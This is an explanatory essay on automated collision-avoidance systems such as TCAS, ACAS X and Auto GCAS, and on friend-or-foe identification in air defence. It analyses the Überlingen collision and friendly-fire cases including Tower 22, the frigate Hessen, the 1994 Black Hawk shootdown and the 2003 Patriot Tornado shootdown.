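Engineers count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 500 ft (about 150 m) horizontally and 100 ft (about 30 m) vertically. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) uses the same definition. The pilot on board clears that limit by 15 m, while the remote pilot falls just short of it. Judging the danger and choosing a direction take nine of the 12.5 seconds, and software can do both almost instantly.

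The example optimistically assumes that the pilots see the other aircraft at 5 km. At a closing speed of 250 m/s, a pilot who first sees it at less than about 3.1 km cannot begin to turn in time. A jet flying at 220 m/s towards a small drone approaching at 30 m/s has the same closing speed, and a drone 1 m across is close to the smallest object that a person with normal sight can make out at 3.1 km.

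A drone has nobody on board to watch for other aircraft, so its operator needs a detect and avoid system, which uses sensors to find other aircraft and software to warn the operator or steer the drone. Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues point out in *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy* that an operator who loses the control link cannot send the drone commands, so the drone must be able to fly safely among other traffic by itself. A system that only warns the operator is therefore not enough.

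### How ACAS X chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines, tests a climb and a descent assuming the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more vertical distance. It then chooses the mildest advisory that leaves enough room. The rules produced many needless alerts as traffic grew denser. Engineers found the rules hard to change because altering one could affect the results of many others.

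Its successor is ACAS X, a family of systems. ACAS Xa is for airliners, Xu for large drones, sXu for small ones and Xr, still in development, for helicopters. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) notes that Xu also gives alerts for remaining well clear, so it covers the last two layers. Drones often climb slowly, so the drone versions can also advise turns.

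ACAS X uses a large table that its developers compute in advance. Each entry gives the expected penalty for taking a particular action in a particular situation. For vertical manoeuvres, a situation consists of the height difference between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they are no longer separated horizontally.

The computation starts at the end, when that time has run out. If the aircraft are also within 100 ft of each other vertically, the cost is very high, and otherwise it is zero. The program then steps back by one interval. For every situation and every possible action, it considers where the two aircraft might be an interval later and how likely each outcome is, and averages the costs it has already worked out for those outcomes. It adds the cost of the action itself and repeats the process for the interval before. In symbols:

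*Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · min *Q*ₖ₋₁(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) is the expected cost of taking action *a* in situation *s* with *k* intervals left, and *c* is the action's immediate cost. *T* is the probability that the next situation is *s*′. The sum is over all possible next situations, and the minimum is over the actions *a*′ available in each. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) describes this kind of calculation, known as a Bellman equation, for an early ACAS Xa prototype.

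The probabilities account for random changes in the other aircraft's speed and for pilots who respond sooner or later than expected. In flight, the sensors cannot determine exactly which situation the aircraft is in, so ACAS X weights the table's entries by the probability of each situation and selects the action with the lowest average penalty.

Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an advisory carries a penalty of 10 (these numbers are invented). If the chance of a near-collision is 0.5% and a climb would cut it to 0.1%, the average penalty is 5 points for doing nothing and 11 for advising a climb, so the system gives no advisory. If the chance is 5% and a climb would cut it to 0.5%, the average penalties are 50 and 15 points, so the system advises a climb. With these penalties, an advisory is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point.

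When two aircraft are level and at nearly the same height, the table may recommend waiting, because it is not yet clear which will end up higher and an early order could send the pilot the wrong way. When a collision is too close for any manoeuvre to help, the table recommends no advisory.

If both aircraft have TCAS or ACAS X, the two systems coordinate. The system on the aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses its manoeuvre first and sends the other a restriction such as "do not climb". In simulations, TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews followed the advisories.

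### Who sets the costs

People have to judge how much worse a collision is than an alert, and therefore how much risk to accept to avoid disturbing pilots. Too many alerts tire crews and make them distrust the system, and they may then ignore an alert about a real danger.

ACAS X's developers spent 15 months adjusting its logic, partly by hand and partly with automated searches, and ran simulations after each change. They had to find a balance acceptable to the FAA, its European counterparts, manufacturers and pilots' associations. Committees of two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, agree the final design by consensus, and regulators then certify the equipment. Test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, and airline pilots later used ACAS Xa for nine months on ordinary flights, which led to further changes.

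Nobody adjusts the collision-avoidance system's numerical penalties in flight, so people made most of the judgements about a particular near miss years earlier, in meetings and simulations. The pilot decides only whether to follow the system's instruction, and current procedures leave little room to refuse.

### The Überlingen collision

That rule about obeying was unclear on 1 July 2002, when a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 ft (about 11 km) over southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working two radar screens about 3 m apart while a colleague rested. The visual conflict warning and the main telephone system were down for maintenance. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute.

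| Seconds before collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Orders the Tupolev to descend | | |
| 36 | | TCAS advises a climb, but the crew keep descending | TCAS advises a descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 29 | Repeats the order | | |
| 22 | | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 19 | Tells the Tupolev that the other aircraft is to its right, when it is to the left | | |
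| 13 | Is busy at the other screen | | Crew report their descent |
| 8 | | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, and the commander had replied that the controller was guiding them down. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger on another radar and rang Zurich three times without getting through.

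Both crews followed their training. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, while DHL's manual put the TCAS advisory first. If both crews had followed the same rule, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, BFU, attributed the collision to the late order, the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory, incomplete and partly contradictory regulations, and the Swiss air navigation company's tolerance of having one controller work alone at night.

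Three months after the accident, the investigators recommended giving TCAS priority. Pilots now follow a TCAS advisory over a controller's instruction, and controllers stop giving separation instructions to an aircraft once they learn that its crew is responding to an advisory. This seems the better rule, since the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their advisories, while the Zurich controller did not know that the Boeing had begun to descend. But the software had a weakness, because it calculated its advisories on the assumption that crews would comply, and it still advised the Tupolev to climb faster when both aircraft were descending.

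### Auto GCAS and the ground

TCAS and ACAS Xa leave the pilot flying the aircraft, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the U.S. Air Force uses on fighters, takes over the controls. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

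Auto GCAS takes the aircraft's position from GPS, compares its projected path with a digital terrain map, and pulls the aircraft up at the last instant. It is designed to act late because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that intervened early would get in their way and tempt them to switch it off. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists a design rule that the system should activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground.

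The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reported that the automatic ground collision avoidance system had saved 15 aircraft (12 F-16s and three F-22s). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower and probably older count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions.

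The combined total dates from April 2022 and includes no F-35s, which have had the system since 2019, so the current figure may well be higher. These real recoveries are stronger evidence than simulations, but the Air Force has not published a matching count of needless activations.

Avoiding the ground is easier than avoiding another aircraft because the ground is mapped and does not move. The Air Force has also developed an air-to-air version of its ground-avoidance system, and a system that combines the two. AFRL described the combined system as close to entering service.

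### Drone traffic management and flights beyond sight

A controller cannot talk to the operators of hundreds of delivery drones, so drone traffic management replaces most of the talking with data. Operators send their planned routes and times to a service provider, whose software compares them with other operators' plans and sends back any changes. During the flight, the service shares positions and warnings. An Army airspace cell does much the same for its battalions, but the users of drone traffic management are mostly companies and can refuse to fly.

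NASA researchers have proposed a mode of flight in which automated aircraft keep themselves apart using shared data and agreed rules. Lacher, Wing and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* that people can give software the authority to act, but a person or organisation must remain accountable for the outcome. Accountability would probably move from pilots and controllers to the companies that operate the aircraft, and perhaps to the firms that supply the traffic data.

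Companies also want one pilot to look after several aircraft. Sakakeeny and colleagues describe a pilot in Texas with one drone that has just taken off, another cruising, a third taxiing at a different airport and a fourth joining the circuit at a small airfield without a control tower. The pilot might have to speak to several controllers at once. Software would have to do much of the work of keeping the drones clear of other traffic while the pilot supervised, and the pilot might know little about what was happening around a drone when it needed help.

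American rules do not yet accommodate these plans. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial operators must keep a drone in sight, either themselves or through a chain of observers, unless they obtain an individual waiver. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond sight. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the final version went to government review on 10 July 2026, and the FAA must by law issue it by 7 December. A senior transport official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* expected it to closely resemble the proposal.

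The disputed part of the proposal is right of way. A crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone. Exceptions include flights to and from airports, the busiest controlled airspace and the most densely populated areas. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reported that more than half of the first round of comments dealt with right of way. The FAA asked for further comments in January 2026.

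The proposal makes it easier to equip a drone, because a small receiver can pick up an aircraft's broadcast, while finding an aircraft that isn't broadcasting takes radar or good cameras. It also makes the crewed aircraft's pilot responsible for avoiding a drone that the pilot may be unable to see. Cheap portable transmitters for crewed aircraft might settle much of the dispute, if pilots carried them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft will communicate and avoid each other.

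### Why delegation works here, and what breaks it

People have delegated so much of collision avoidance to software partly because time is short, but air defence crews are short of time too. Other features of collision avoidance also help explain the delegation. Both pilots in a near miss want to avoid a collision, so neither is trying to deceive the other's system, and there are few actions to choose from. A needless climb usually changes the aircraft's height by a few hundred feet and causes some annoyance, but unlike a needless missile shot, it can be undone a minute later.

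Testing in millions of simulated encounters can substitute for an explanation of a system's advice when everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, but battle managers rarely have that agreement. Pilots follow an ACAS X advisory without knowing which entries in the table produced it. Shannon Pallone's Space Force team, in contrast, removed automation from a system because battle managers could not explain its answers. TCAS and ACAS X also broadcast a report of every advisory to climb or descend, so regulators can keep checking how they perform in service.

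War removes several of these advantages. Many aircraft broadcast a position taken from satellite navigation, and an enemy can jam or falsify the satellite signals. TCAS and ACAS X have some protection because they check a broadcast position by querying the other aircraft's transponder and can calculate its distance from the reply time. Jamming the transponder frequencies would defeat that check. A drone with its own radar or camera may still avoid traffic when jamming cuts off its operator. But if Auto GCAS had no GPS and had to estimate the aircraft's position from its motion, it would gradually become less accurate about where the mountains are.

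Military crews may also switch off their transponders so that the enemy cannot find them. Some gliders and ultralights carry none, so the problem exists in peacetime too. Even an aircraft that cooperates may not be safe. TCAS performed as designed when an airliner and a U.S. Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. Katz and colleagues see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters through ACAS Xr.

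Two fighters flying in formation 50 m apart at the same height are always within the near-collision limits, so a civil collision-avoidance system would keep issuing instructions to separate. Crews can silence the system, or engineers can write separate rules for aircraft in the same formation. The second option requires a reliable way to identify which aircraft belong to the formation, and a large drone swarm would need the same.

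ACAS X also assumes that the other aircraft's unexpected movements are random and average out to zero. An interceptor drone trying to ram its target corrects its course each time the target dodges, so the table's probabilities would understate the danger. The software would try to avoid such a drone much as it would avoid a glider without a transponder, and would not help an air defence crew tell the two apart.

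## Identifying aircraft and drones as friendly or hostile

Before an air defence crew can decide whether to fire, someone must determine whether a radar contact that sends no identification signal is, for example, a glider or an attacking drone. Under NATO doctrine, the joint force commander initially holds the authority to label an object, called identification authority. The commander normally delegates it to the air component commander and may also allow lower-level units to hold it.

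Identifying an aircraft as hostile does not by itself permit an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, a 2017 manual on defence against aircraft and missiles that was replaced by a 2023 edition, distinguishes commit authority from engagement authority. A unit with commit authority may send a fighter towards an aircraft or have a missile battery track it, but it needs engagement authority to fire. Commanders sometimes delegate commit authority but keep engagement authority, so that a junior unit cannot escalate a conflict by accident.

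### From detection to a label

A sensor first has to detect the object. The US Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a manual on defence against drones, lists ways a skilled drone operator can make this harder, such as flying low behind buildings or approaching against the wind so that troops do not hear the motor. No single type of sensor is fully effective, so the manual recommends combining radar, radio receivers, microphones and cameras with soldiers who watch the sky.

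If detection fails, the later steps never begin. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to the Associated Press' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Army review found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. About 20 minutes before the strike, a loudspeaker had announced the all-clear and the soldiers had taken off their helmets.

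Each detection gives an object's position. Tracking software joins successive detections into a path, which also shows the object's speed and course, and sometimes where it took off. If two objects pass close together, the software may attach the label of one to the other.

The crew then interrogates the object using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that gets a reply only from a transponder with the right codes. NATO requires aircraft entering a theatre of operations to carry the current version, Mode 5, but Denmark and the Netherlands recorded in 2024 that they had not finished introducing it. Mode 5 also includes a "lethal interrogation". NATO wants crews to use this sparingly, as a safeguard against friendly fire during an engagement, and never as evidence that an object is hostile.

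Staff also compare the track with the routes, heights and times in the published orders. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, they assume an aircraft is friendly while it follows the rules, and may assume it is hostile if it breaks them and nothing else identifies it. Either assumption can be wrong, because an enemy who has discovered a corridor can fly along it, and a friendly pilot with a damaged aircraft may break the rules to take the shortest way home.

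The object's behaviour also provides evidence, as do its shape, sound and radio emissions, which sensors can compare with those of known types. Once staff have identified one aircraft in a formation, they may give the others the same label, which the manual compares to "guilt by association". This saves time, but a mistake about one aircraft is then applied to the whole formation.

As a last step, a person may identify the object by sight, through a camera or from a fighter sent to intercept it. NATO calls visual identification of aircraft difficult and risky. For drones, the US Army tells observers to note either the wingspan and tail or the number of rotors, along with any payload.

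The person with identification authority then assigns the label, usually by following an identification matrix. This is a decision tree that commanders approve beforehand, with branches such as "no IFF reply, but on a published route at the right time". Staff keep checking the track because new evidence can change the label.

### What a missing IFF reply proves

A friendly aircraft may fail to answer an identification query because its crew switched off the transponder, loaded the previous day's codes or flew behind a hill. Airliners carry civil transponders, which cannot answer a military Mode 5 query.

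Suppose a control unit follows 1,000 tracks in a day, of which 990 are friendly and 10 hostile. If 5% of the friendly aircraft fail to reply and no hostile one can, about 50 friendly tracks and all 10 hostile ones will be silent. Silence therefore raises the chance that a track is hostile from 1% to about 17%, but about five out of six silent tracks are still friendly.

A correct reply to an identification signal is much stronger evidence than silence, since an enemy should not have the codes. How strongly silence suggests that an aircraft is hostile depends on how many friendly aircraft normally reply. Suppose 990 of 1,000 tracks are friendly and 10 are hostile. If the friendly tracks are small drones without transponders, all 1,000 tracks are silent, and the chance that any given one is hostile stays at 1%.

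### Identity, hostile act and hostile intent

An aircraft's identity depends on who operates it. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give unit commanders the right and the duty to defend their units against either.

Whether an aircraft is a threat does not always depend on whether it belongs to an enemy. Civil aircraft, including an adversary's, may use international air corridors until the authorities close them, so a scheduled flight by an enemy country's airline is not a target merely because of its nationality. If an unidentified drone dives at a ship, the crew may defend the ship without knowing who launched the drone.

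Intent is harder to establish because the same movement can have several explanations. An aircraft flying low and straight towards a base may be attacking, or it may be a friendly aircraft with a failed radio trying to land. A drone circling over troops may be finding targets for enemy artillery, or it may have lost its control link and be circling until the link returns.

Governments also decide which conduct counts as a threat. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that updated American guidance treats unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility as a threat. An unarmed camera drone hovering over such a facility now meets the criterion. Software could apply that rule to a drone's position, but the position would not show whether the operator was a spy or a tourist.

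### Weapons control status and the burden of proof

Commanders tell crews how to treat uncertain cases by setting a weapons control status. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, define each status below for crews defending against small drones. The last column is inferred from these definitions.

| Status | What the crew may fire at | A drone that nobody can identify |
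|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a higher authority's order | The crew holds fire |
| Weapons tight | Drones recognised as hostile | The crew holds fire |
| Weapons free | Any drone not positively recognised as friendly | The crew may fire |

Under weapons tight, a crew may fire only at objects shown to be enemies, while under weapons free it may fire at anything not shown to be a friend. If the control unit in the example had no other evidence about its 60 silent tracks, a crew could fire at none of them under weapons tight. Under weapons free, it could fire at all 60 and would hit about 50 friends.

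Weapons free makes sense mainly where planners have kept friendly aircraft out, so almost everything left is hostile. The right of self-defence applies under every weapons control status. The U.S. Air Force notes that this right may not extend to defending others, which depends on the special instructions.

### Why rare enemies produce false alarms

Suppose software classifies the same 1,000 tracks and mislabels 1% of friends and 1% of enemies. On average, it correctly labels 9.9 of the 10 enemies as hostile, but it also labels 9.9 of the 990 friends as hostile. Only half of its hostile labels are therefore correct, even though it classifies 99% of all tracks correctly.

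If 10 of 1,000 tracks are enemies, the odds that a given track is hostile are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. An enemy is 99 times as likely as a friend to be labelled hostile (99% against 1%), so a hostile label multiplies the odds by 99. That makes them even, which means half of the hostile labels are correct. If traffic grows to 10,000 tracks and there are still only 10 enemies, the starting odds fall to 1 to 999, and only 9% of hostile labels are correct.

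A second sensor with the same error rate multiplies the odds by 99 again if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. In the table, a track counts as hostile only if every classifier labels it hostile.

| Friendly tracks (plus 10 hostile) | Classifiers | Enemies labelled hostile | Friends labelled hostile | Hostile labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | One | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
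| 9,990 | One | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 990 | Two, independent | 9.8 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 9,990 | Two, independent | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |
| 990 | Two, where the second repeats half of the first's mistakes | 9.85 | 4.95 | 67% |

Requiring two independent classifiers to agree raises the average number of missed enemies here only from 0.1 to 0.2. The two disagree about roughly 20 tracks, nearly all of them friendly, and a person could reasonably examine those.

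It is difficult to make identification checks independent of each other. Two cameras pointed into the same fog tend to fail together, as do two programs trained on the same pictures. A radar and a camera are a better pair, but if both armies use the same model of drone, both sensors may recognise the model correctly and still get its owner wrong.

The decision to fire depends on the harm a mistake would do as well as the probability that the object is hostile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff leave the commander to weigh confidence in an identification against the risk of a mistake. In a simple model, firing does less expected harm than waiting when the odds that the object is hostile exceed the harm of hitting a friend divided by the harm of letting an enemy through.

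If a commander considers losing a friendly aircrew ten times as bad as letting one enemy through, the odds that an aircraft is hostile must be above 10 to 1, a probability of 91%, before firing. In the example, one classifier falls well short of that, but two independent ones together exceed it. If the possible friend is a cheap drone and the possible enemy could kill soldiers, the commander might put the ratio at 1 to 20, and a probability of 5% would be enough. Similarly, according to the manual, a commander facing a mass raid by aircraft and cruise missiles, possibly with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, may accept weaker identification and more friendly fire to stop any of them getting through.

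### Small drones over Ukraine

Ukrainian soldiers sometimes see no alternative to shooting at any drone they notice, jamming every radio-controlled drone nearby or cutting the cables of fibre-optic drones, according to Business Insider reporting relayed by the news agency UNIAN. One soldier said that everyone in his unit carried scissors to cut the cables. Mykyta Rozhkov of the manufacturer Frontline Robotics suggested that it may be better to shoot down something like a drone flying at you from less than 100 m away. At 30 m/s, a drone covers that distance in just over three seconds.

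Rozhkov called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. The total is unknown, so nobody can check this claim. Jamming adds to the losses because it affects every drone on a frequency and can be used without identifying a target. Baker, writing for Business Insider, reported that Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drones have used the same frequencies as Russia's Zala drones, so jamming meant for one can bring down the other.

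Small drones often have no identification friend or foe (IFF) system, and many look alike. According to the US Army manual, both sides may also fly the same model. If each side flies half the drones of a given model, even a soldier who recognises it every time cannot tell from the model alone whose drone it is.

Several of these problems combined in the loss of a Switchblade 600, an American-made loitering munition that Ukrainian troops had launched at an important target. According to the news site Novyny Donbasu, which cited the electronic warfare specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov, Ukrainian jamming cut the operator's control. The munition returned to a backup point and began circling near Ukrainian positions. A monitoring system marked it as hostile, and a crew with interceptor drones mistook it for an enemy V2U drone and shot it down.

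Ukrainian jamming had caused the munition's suspicious behaviour. The outline in the interceptor crew's camera was consistent with a Switchblade, but it also looked familiar, and the crew was watching an object that the system had already marked as hostile. They may have taken the mark and the outline as two separate signs that it was hostile. Beskrestnov said interceptor pilots have only seconds to identify a target while commanders demand immediate results.

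Drone operators sometimes try to prevent such losses by telling neighbouring units when and in which direction they will fly. These notices cost almost nothing and require no equipment on the drone. They are less useful if the flight starts late or jamming changes its route. A notice of the Switchblade's outward flight would not have explained why it was circling near its own side, unless the notice also gave the backup point.

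Delta, Ukraine's online battle management system, has a layer for tracking and managing Ukrainian drones. UNIAN reports that this layer could reduce friendly fire, but does not cite any measurements of its effect. Live tracking should handle delays better than a message sent beforehand. However, it covers only drones whose positions reach the system, and jamming that cuts an operator's control may also block the position reports.

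Caution also causes losses. In 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*, Beskrestnov said that interceptor pilots often hesitate to attack unfamiliar aircraft because the aircraft might be expensive. If the aircraft is Russian, the hesitation gives it more time to find a target.

Russian forces also seem to have trouble recognising their own drones. United24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* reported that mobile fire groups often do not know the flight paths of friendly drones, and that soldiers who shoot one down present the wreckage as Ukrainian to collect a reward. The outlet is Ukrainian and has an interest in the story, though it cites The Moscow Times. If the account is right, the reward also leads soldiers to hide mistakes that commanders would need to count.

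### The drone that hit Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone struck the sleeping quarters of Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. A day later, Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, quoted officials who said the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time. The Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* then reported an early military assessment that the drone had probably flown too low to detect.

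The Army's inquiry, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained, reached a third conclusion, that nobody interrogated or assessed the incoming object. At 5:30 a.m. the night crew was watching an American drone finish its flight. At 5:31, four minutes before the explosion, an unknown object appeared on radar, approaching from the south. The crew kept watching the friendly drone and kept the base's powerful camera on it.

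Crew members said they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens. They recalled two objects that they had judged to be birds or too far away to matter. According to the inquiry, the returning drone distracted the crew, but they did not mistake the attacking drone for it, contrary to what the first reports suggested. The attackers may have timed the strike to coincide with the drone's return.

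The investigators blamed the crew and its leaders, but other conditions made the mistake more likely. The radars did not classify objects as drones. The crew worked 12-hour night shifts. Because an enlisted leader was in charge, they did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions. Four months earlier, Army Central, the headquarters responsible for the region, had refused the base an air defence system that could shoot drones down. It also refused a request for a better radar. The base had only electronic systems for disabling or diverting drones.

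The crew had about four minutes, in which they could have told everyone to take cover without first identifying the object. The US Army's counter-drone manual places the warning before identification, because a false alarm only interrupts sleep, while failing to warn of a real attack can get people killed. By the odds rule above, even a small chance of an attack would justify the alarm, and about 90 minutes earlier the crew had received a report that militias were discussing one. But if the alarm sounds for every bird, troops will eventually stop taking cover.

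### The frigate that fired at an American drone

A month later the German frigate Hessen made the opposite mistake, treating a friendly drone as hostile. The frigate had just reached the Red Sea to protect merchant ships from drone and missile attacks by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Its crew fired two long-range missiles at an unmanned aircraft that gave no IFF reply. Sprenger (2024), in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*, reported that the target was an American MQ-9 reconnaissance drone, and an American official confirmed that it had continued its mission undamaged.

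According to a German parliamentary briefing quoted in marineforum's *"Hesse" on fire*, calls to identify the drone failed, and the ship informed allied ships and aircraft before acting under its rules of engagement. The briefing attributed the misses to a fault in one of the ship's radars. Officials cited in DW's *Red Sea crisis* (2024) said the crew had asked allies whether the drone was theirs, received no answer or a negative one, and concluded that it was hostile. The head of the German navy called the engagement "textbook".

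If so, the textbook looks weak on this point. The crew could check IFF and ask the allies, but both checks could fail for the same reason, as in the last row of the classifier table. The drone was flying with its transponder off, and the Americans had apparently not told the allied operations centres about it. The Hessen was also part of a European Union mission, which The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* describes as outside the command and communications structure of the American-led one. The failure of both checks to identify the drone was therefore much weaker evidence that it was hostile than two independent warnings would have been.

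The drone's behaviour was ambiguous. It flew at less than 500 km/h and was passing the frigate, not heading for it. But Bruxelles2 (2024) reported that 15 merchant ships were in the area, and a drone that misses the warship may still hit one of them. The risk of waiting depends on the drone's distance. At 500 km/h a drone takes 72 seconds to cover 10 km, during which the crew could have called again or watched for a turn towards a ship.

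Within days the Hessen shot down two drones that approached from the Yemeni coast and came fairly close, so the danger was real. A rule that forbade the crew to fire at anything that might be friendly could have led to deaths. It would probably have helped more if the Americans had given the European ships a reliable way to ask about drones missing from the shared picture, even if the answer was only "do not fire".

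### Which parts software can take over

Software is well suited to comparing radar returns, radio emissions or camera images with a library of known types. Engineers can later check each result and measure how often the software is wrong. The software also works faster than a tired crew and keeps monitoring the other tracks when a friendly drone comes in to land.

The library has to be current, and the program must return "unknown" when nothing fits. If it always has to choose the nearest match, it may label a new friendly drone as an old enemy one. Commanders also need to know how often the program errs in their own traffic, because with the 1% error rate in the example, 50% or only 9% of hostile labels could be correct, depending on how much of the traffic is hostile.

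Software can also compare tracks with published routes and flight notices. Even without identifying anything, it could have helped at Tower 22 by raising an alarm whenever an unknown track approached the base and nobody assessed it within, say, 30 seconds. People would have to choose the time limit and accept some false alarms caused by birds.

Judging intent is harder to delegate to a program because there are far fewer confirmed examples of hostile intent than of particular engines or wing shapes, and an enemy who learns what the program looks for can avoid it. Sensors may also miss important evidence, such as a militia's post on social media or an officer's knowledge that an ally flies unlisted missions nearby. A person can use such evidence only if there is time to ask somebody or wait for the object to turn. When a drone is three seconds away, the soldier applies a rule for unidentified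 objects, and the commander has already made the useful judgement by choosing that rule.

Some air defence systems already identify aircraft automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual lists Patriot missile batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system as examples. According to the manual, automatic identification reduces workload and is faster when the sky is crowded, but it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or accidental protection for an enemy.

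A plain red symbol on the display doesn't show a crew whether a track has just launched a missile or merely failed to answer a query. If the display had also shown the reasons for the symbol, such as "no IFF reply, circling, type uncertain", the crew that shot down the Switchblade might have asked whether anyone nearby had lost one.

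## What friendly-fire cases show about people and automated air defence

Crews can set Patriot batteries and Aegis warships to launch missiles automatically at tracks they label hostile. In most of the friendly-fire cases below, though, a person decided to fire. The cases show what information that person had and whether anyone else could have stopped the shot.

### How an engagement is authorised

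Commanders often decide how far down to delegate engagement authority by the type of target. A commander may keep decisions about crewed aircraft at a headquarters, where staff can ring an air base and ask what is flying, but leave decisions about ballistic missiles to the battery, because missiles arrive within minutes and carry no crew. If software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the decision therefore also moves to a junior crew with little time.

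Normally, the system calculates whether an interceptor can reach the target, the person with engagement authority gives the order to engage, and an operator fires. American doctrine has several orders for stopping. "Cease engagement" ends the firing sequence against one target, and "cease fire" stops further shots while the crew keep tracking. Both let missiles already in flight carry on, so neither protects an aircraft if an officer notices the mistake just after launch. Only "hold fire", the emergency order, also tells the crew to keep those missiles from hitting, if the equipment allows it.

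In semi-automatic mode, the system launches only after the operator acts. In automatic mode, it fires at every target that meets criteria such as speed, height and heading, unless the operator intervenes. The commander sets those criteria and decides when to switch automatic mode on. Under the American directive, a system in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

The change of mode also reverses the effect of hesitation. Suppose a track appears 15 seconds before the last useful moment to launch, and the operator needs 20 seconds to check what it is. In semi-automatic mode the crew miss the chance to shoot down what may be a missile, while in automatic mode the system fires before the operator has finished checking and may hit a friendly aircraft.

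### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two U.S. Air Force F-15s shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. No automatic weapon was involved. The General Accounting Office reviewed the Air Force's inquiry in 1997, and Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational researcher, reconstructed the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

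The fighter pilots had about eight minutes between their first radar contact and their shots. They interrogated the helicopters by IFF, but the Army crews were transmitting the code for flights outside the zone, because nobody had told them that a different code applied inside it. The lead pilot also tried an encrypted IFF mode and got a friendly reply for about a second, then nothing. The helicopter crews were listening on another radio frequency, so they could not hear the fighters.

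Controllers aboard an airborne radar aircraft had spoken to the helicopters that morning and had marked them as friendly on their screens. They did not tell the lead pilot this when he reported the contacts. He then flew past at high speed and identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Soviet-made type that Iraq used. The helicopters were Black Hawks carrying extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds. When the lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman answered "Tally two", meaning that he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Hinds.

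An officer on the radar aircraft had the authority to stop the attack but did not use it. Snook attributed the accident to "practical drift", in which each unit's habits slowly move away from the written procedures. This causes little trouble until units with different habits have to rely on one another. Here the Army and the Air Force had developed different habits for codes, frequencies and flight schedules, and each check depended on someone else having done their own.

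### Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait, 2003

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its two crew. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were the target. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

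The Tornado did not respond to the battery's IFF query, probably because its equipment had failed, and the battery lacked the codes for a simpler mode that might have worked. The battery also had no working link to its headquarters, which could have told the battery crew about returning aircraft. British investigators criticised the classification criteria as too broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile, not just the threat from Iraq. They concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

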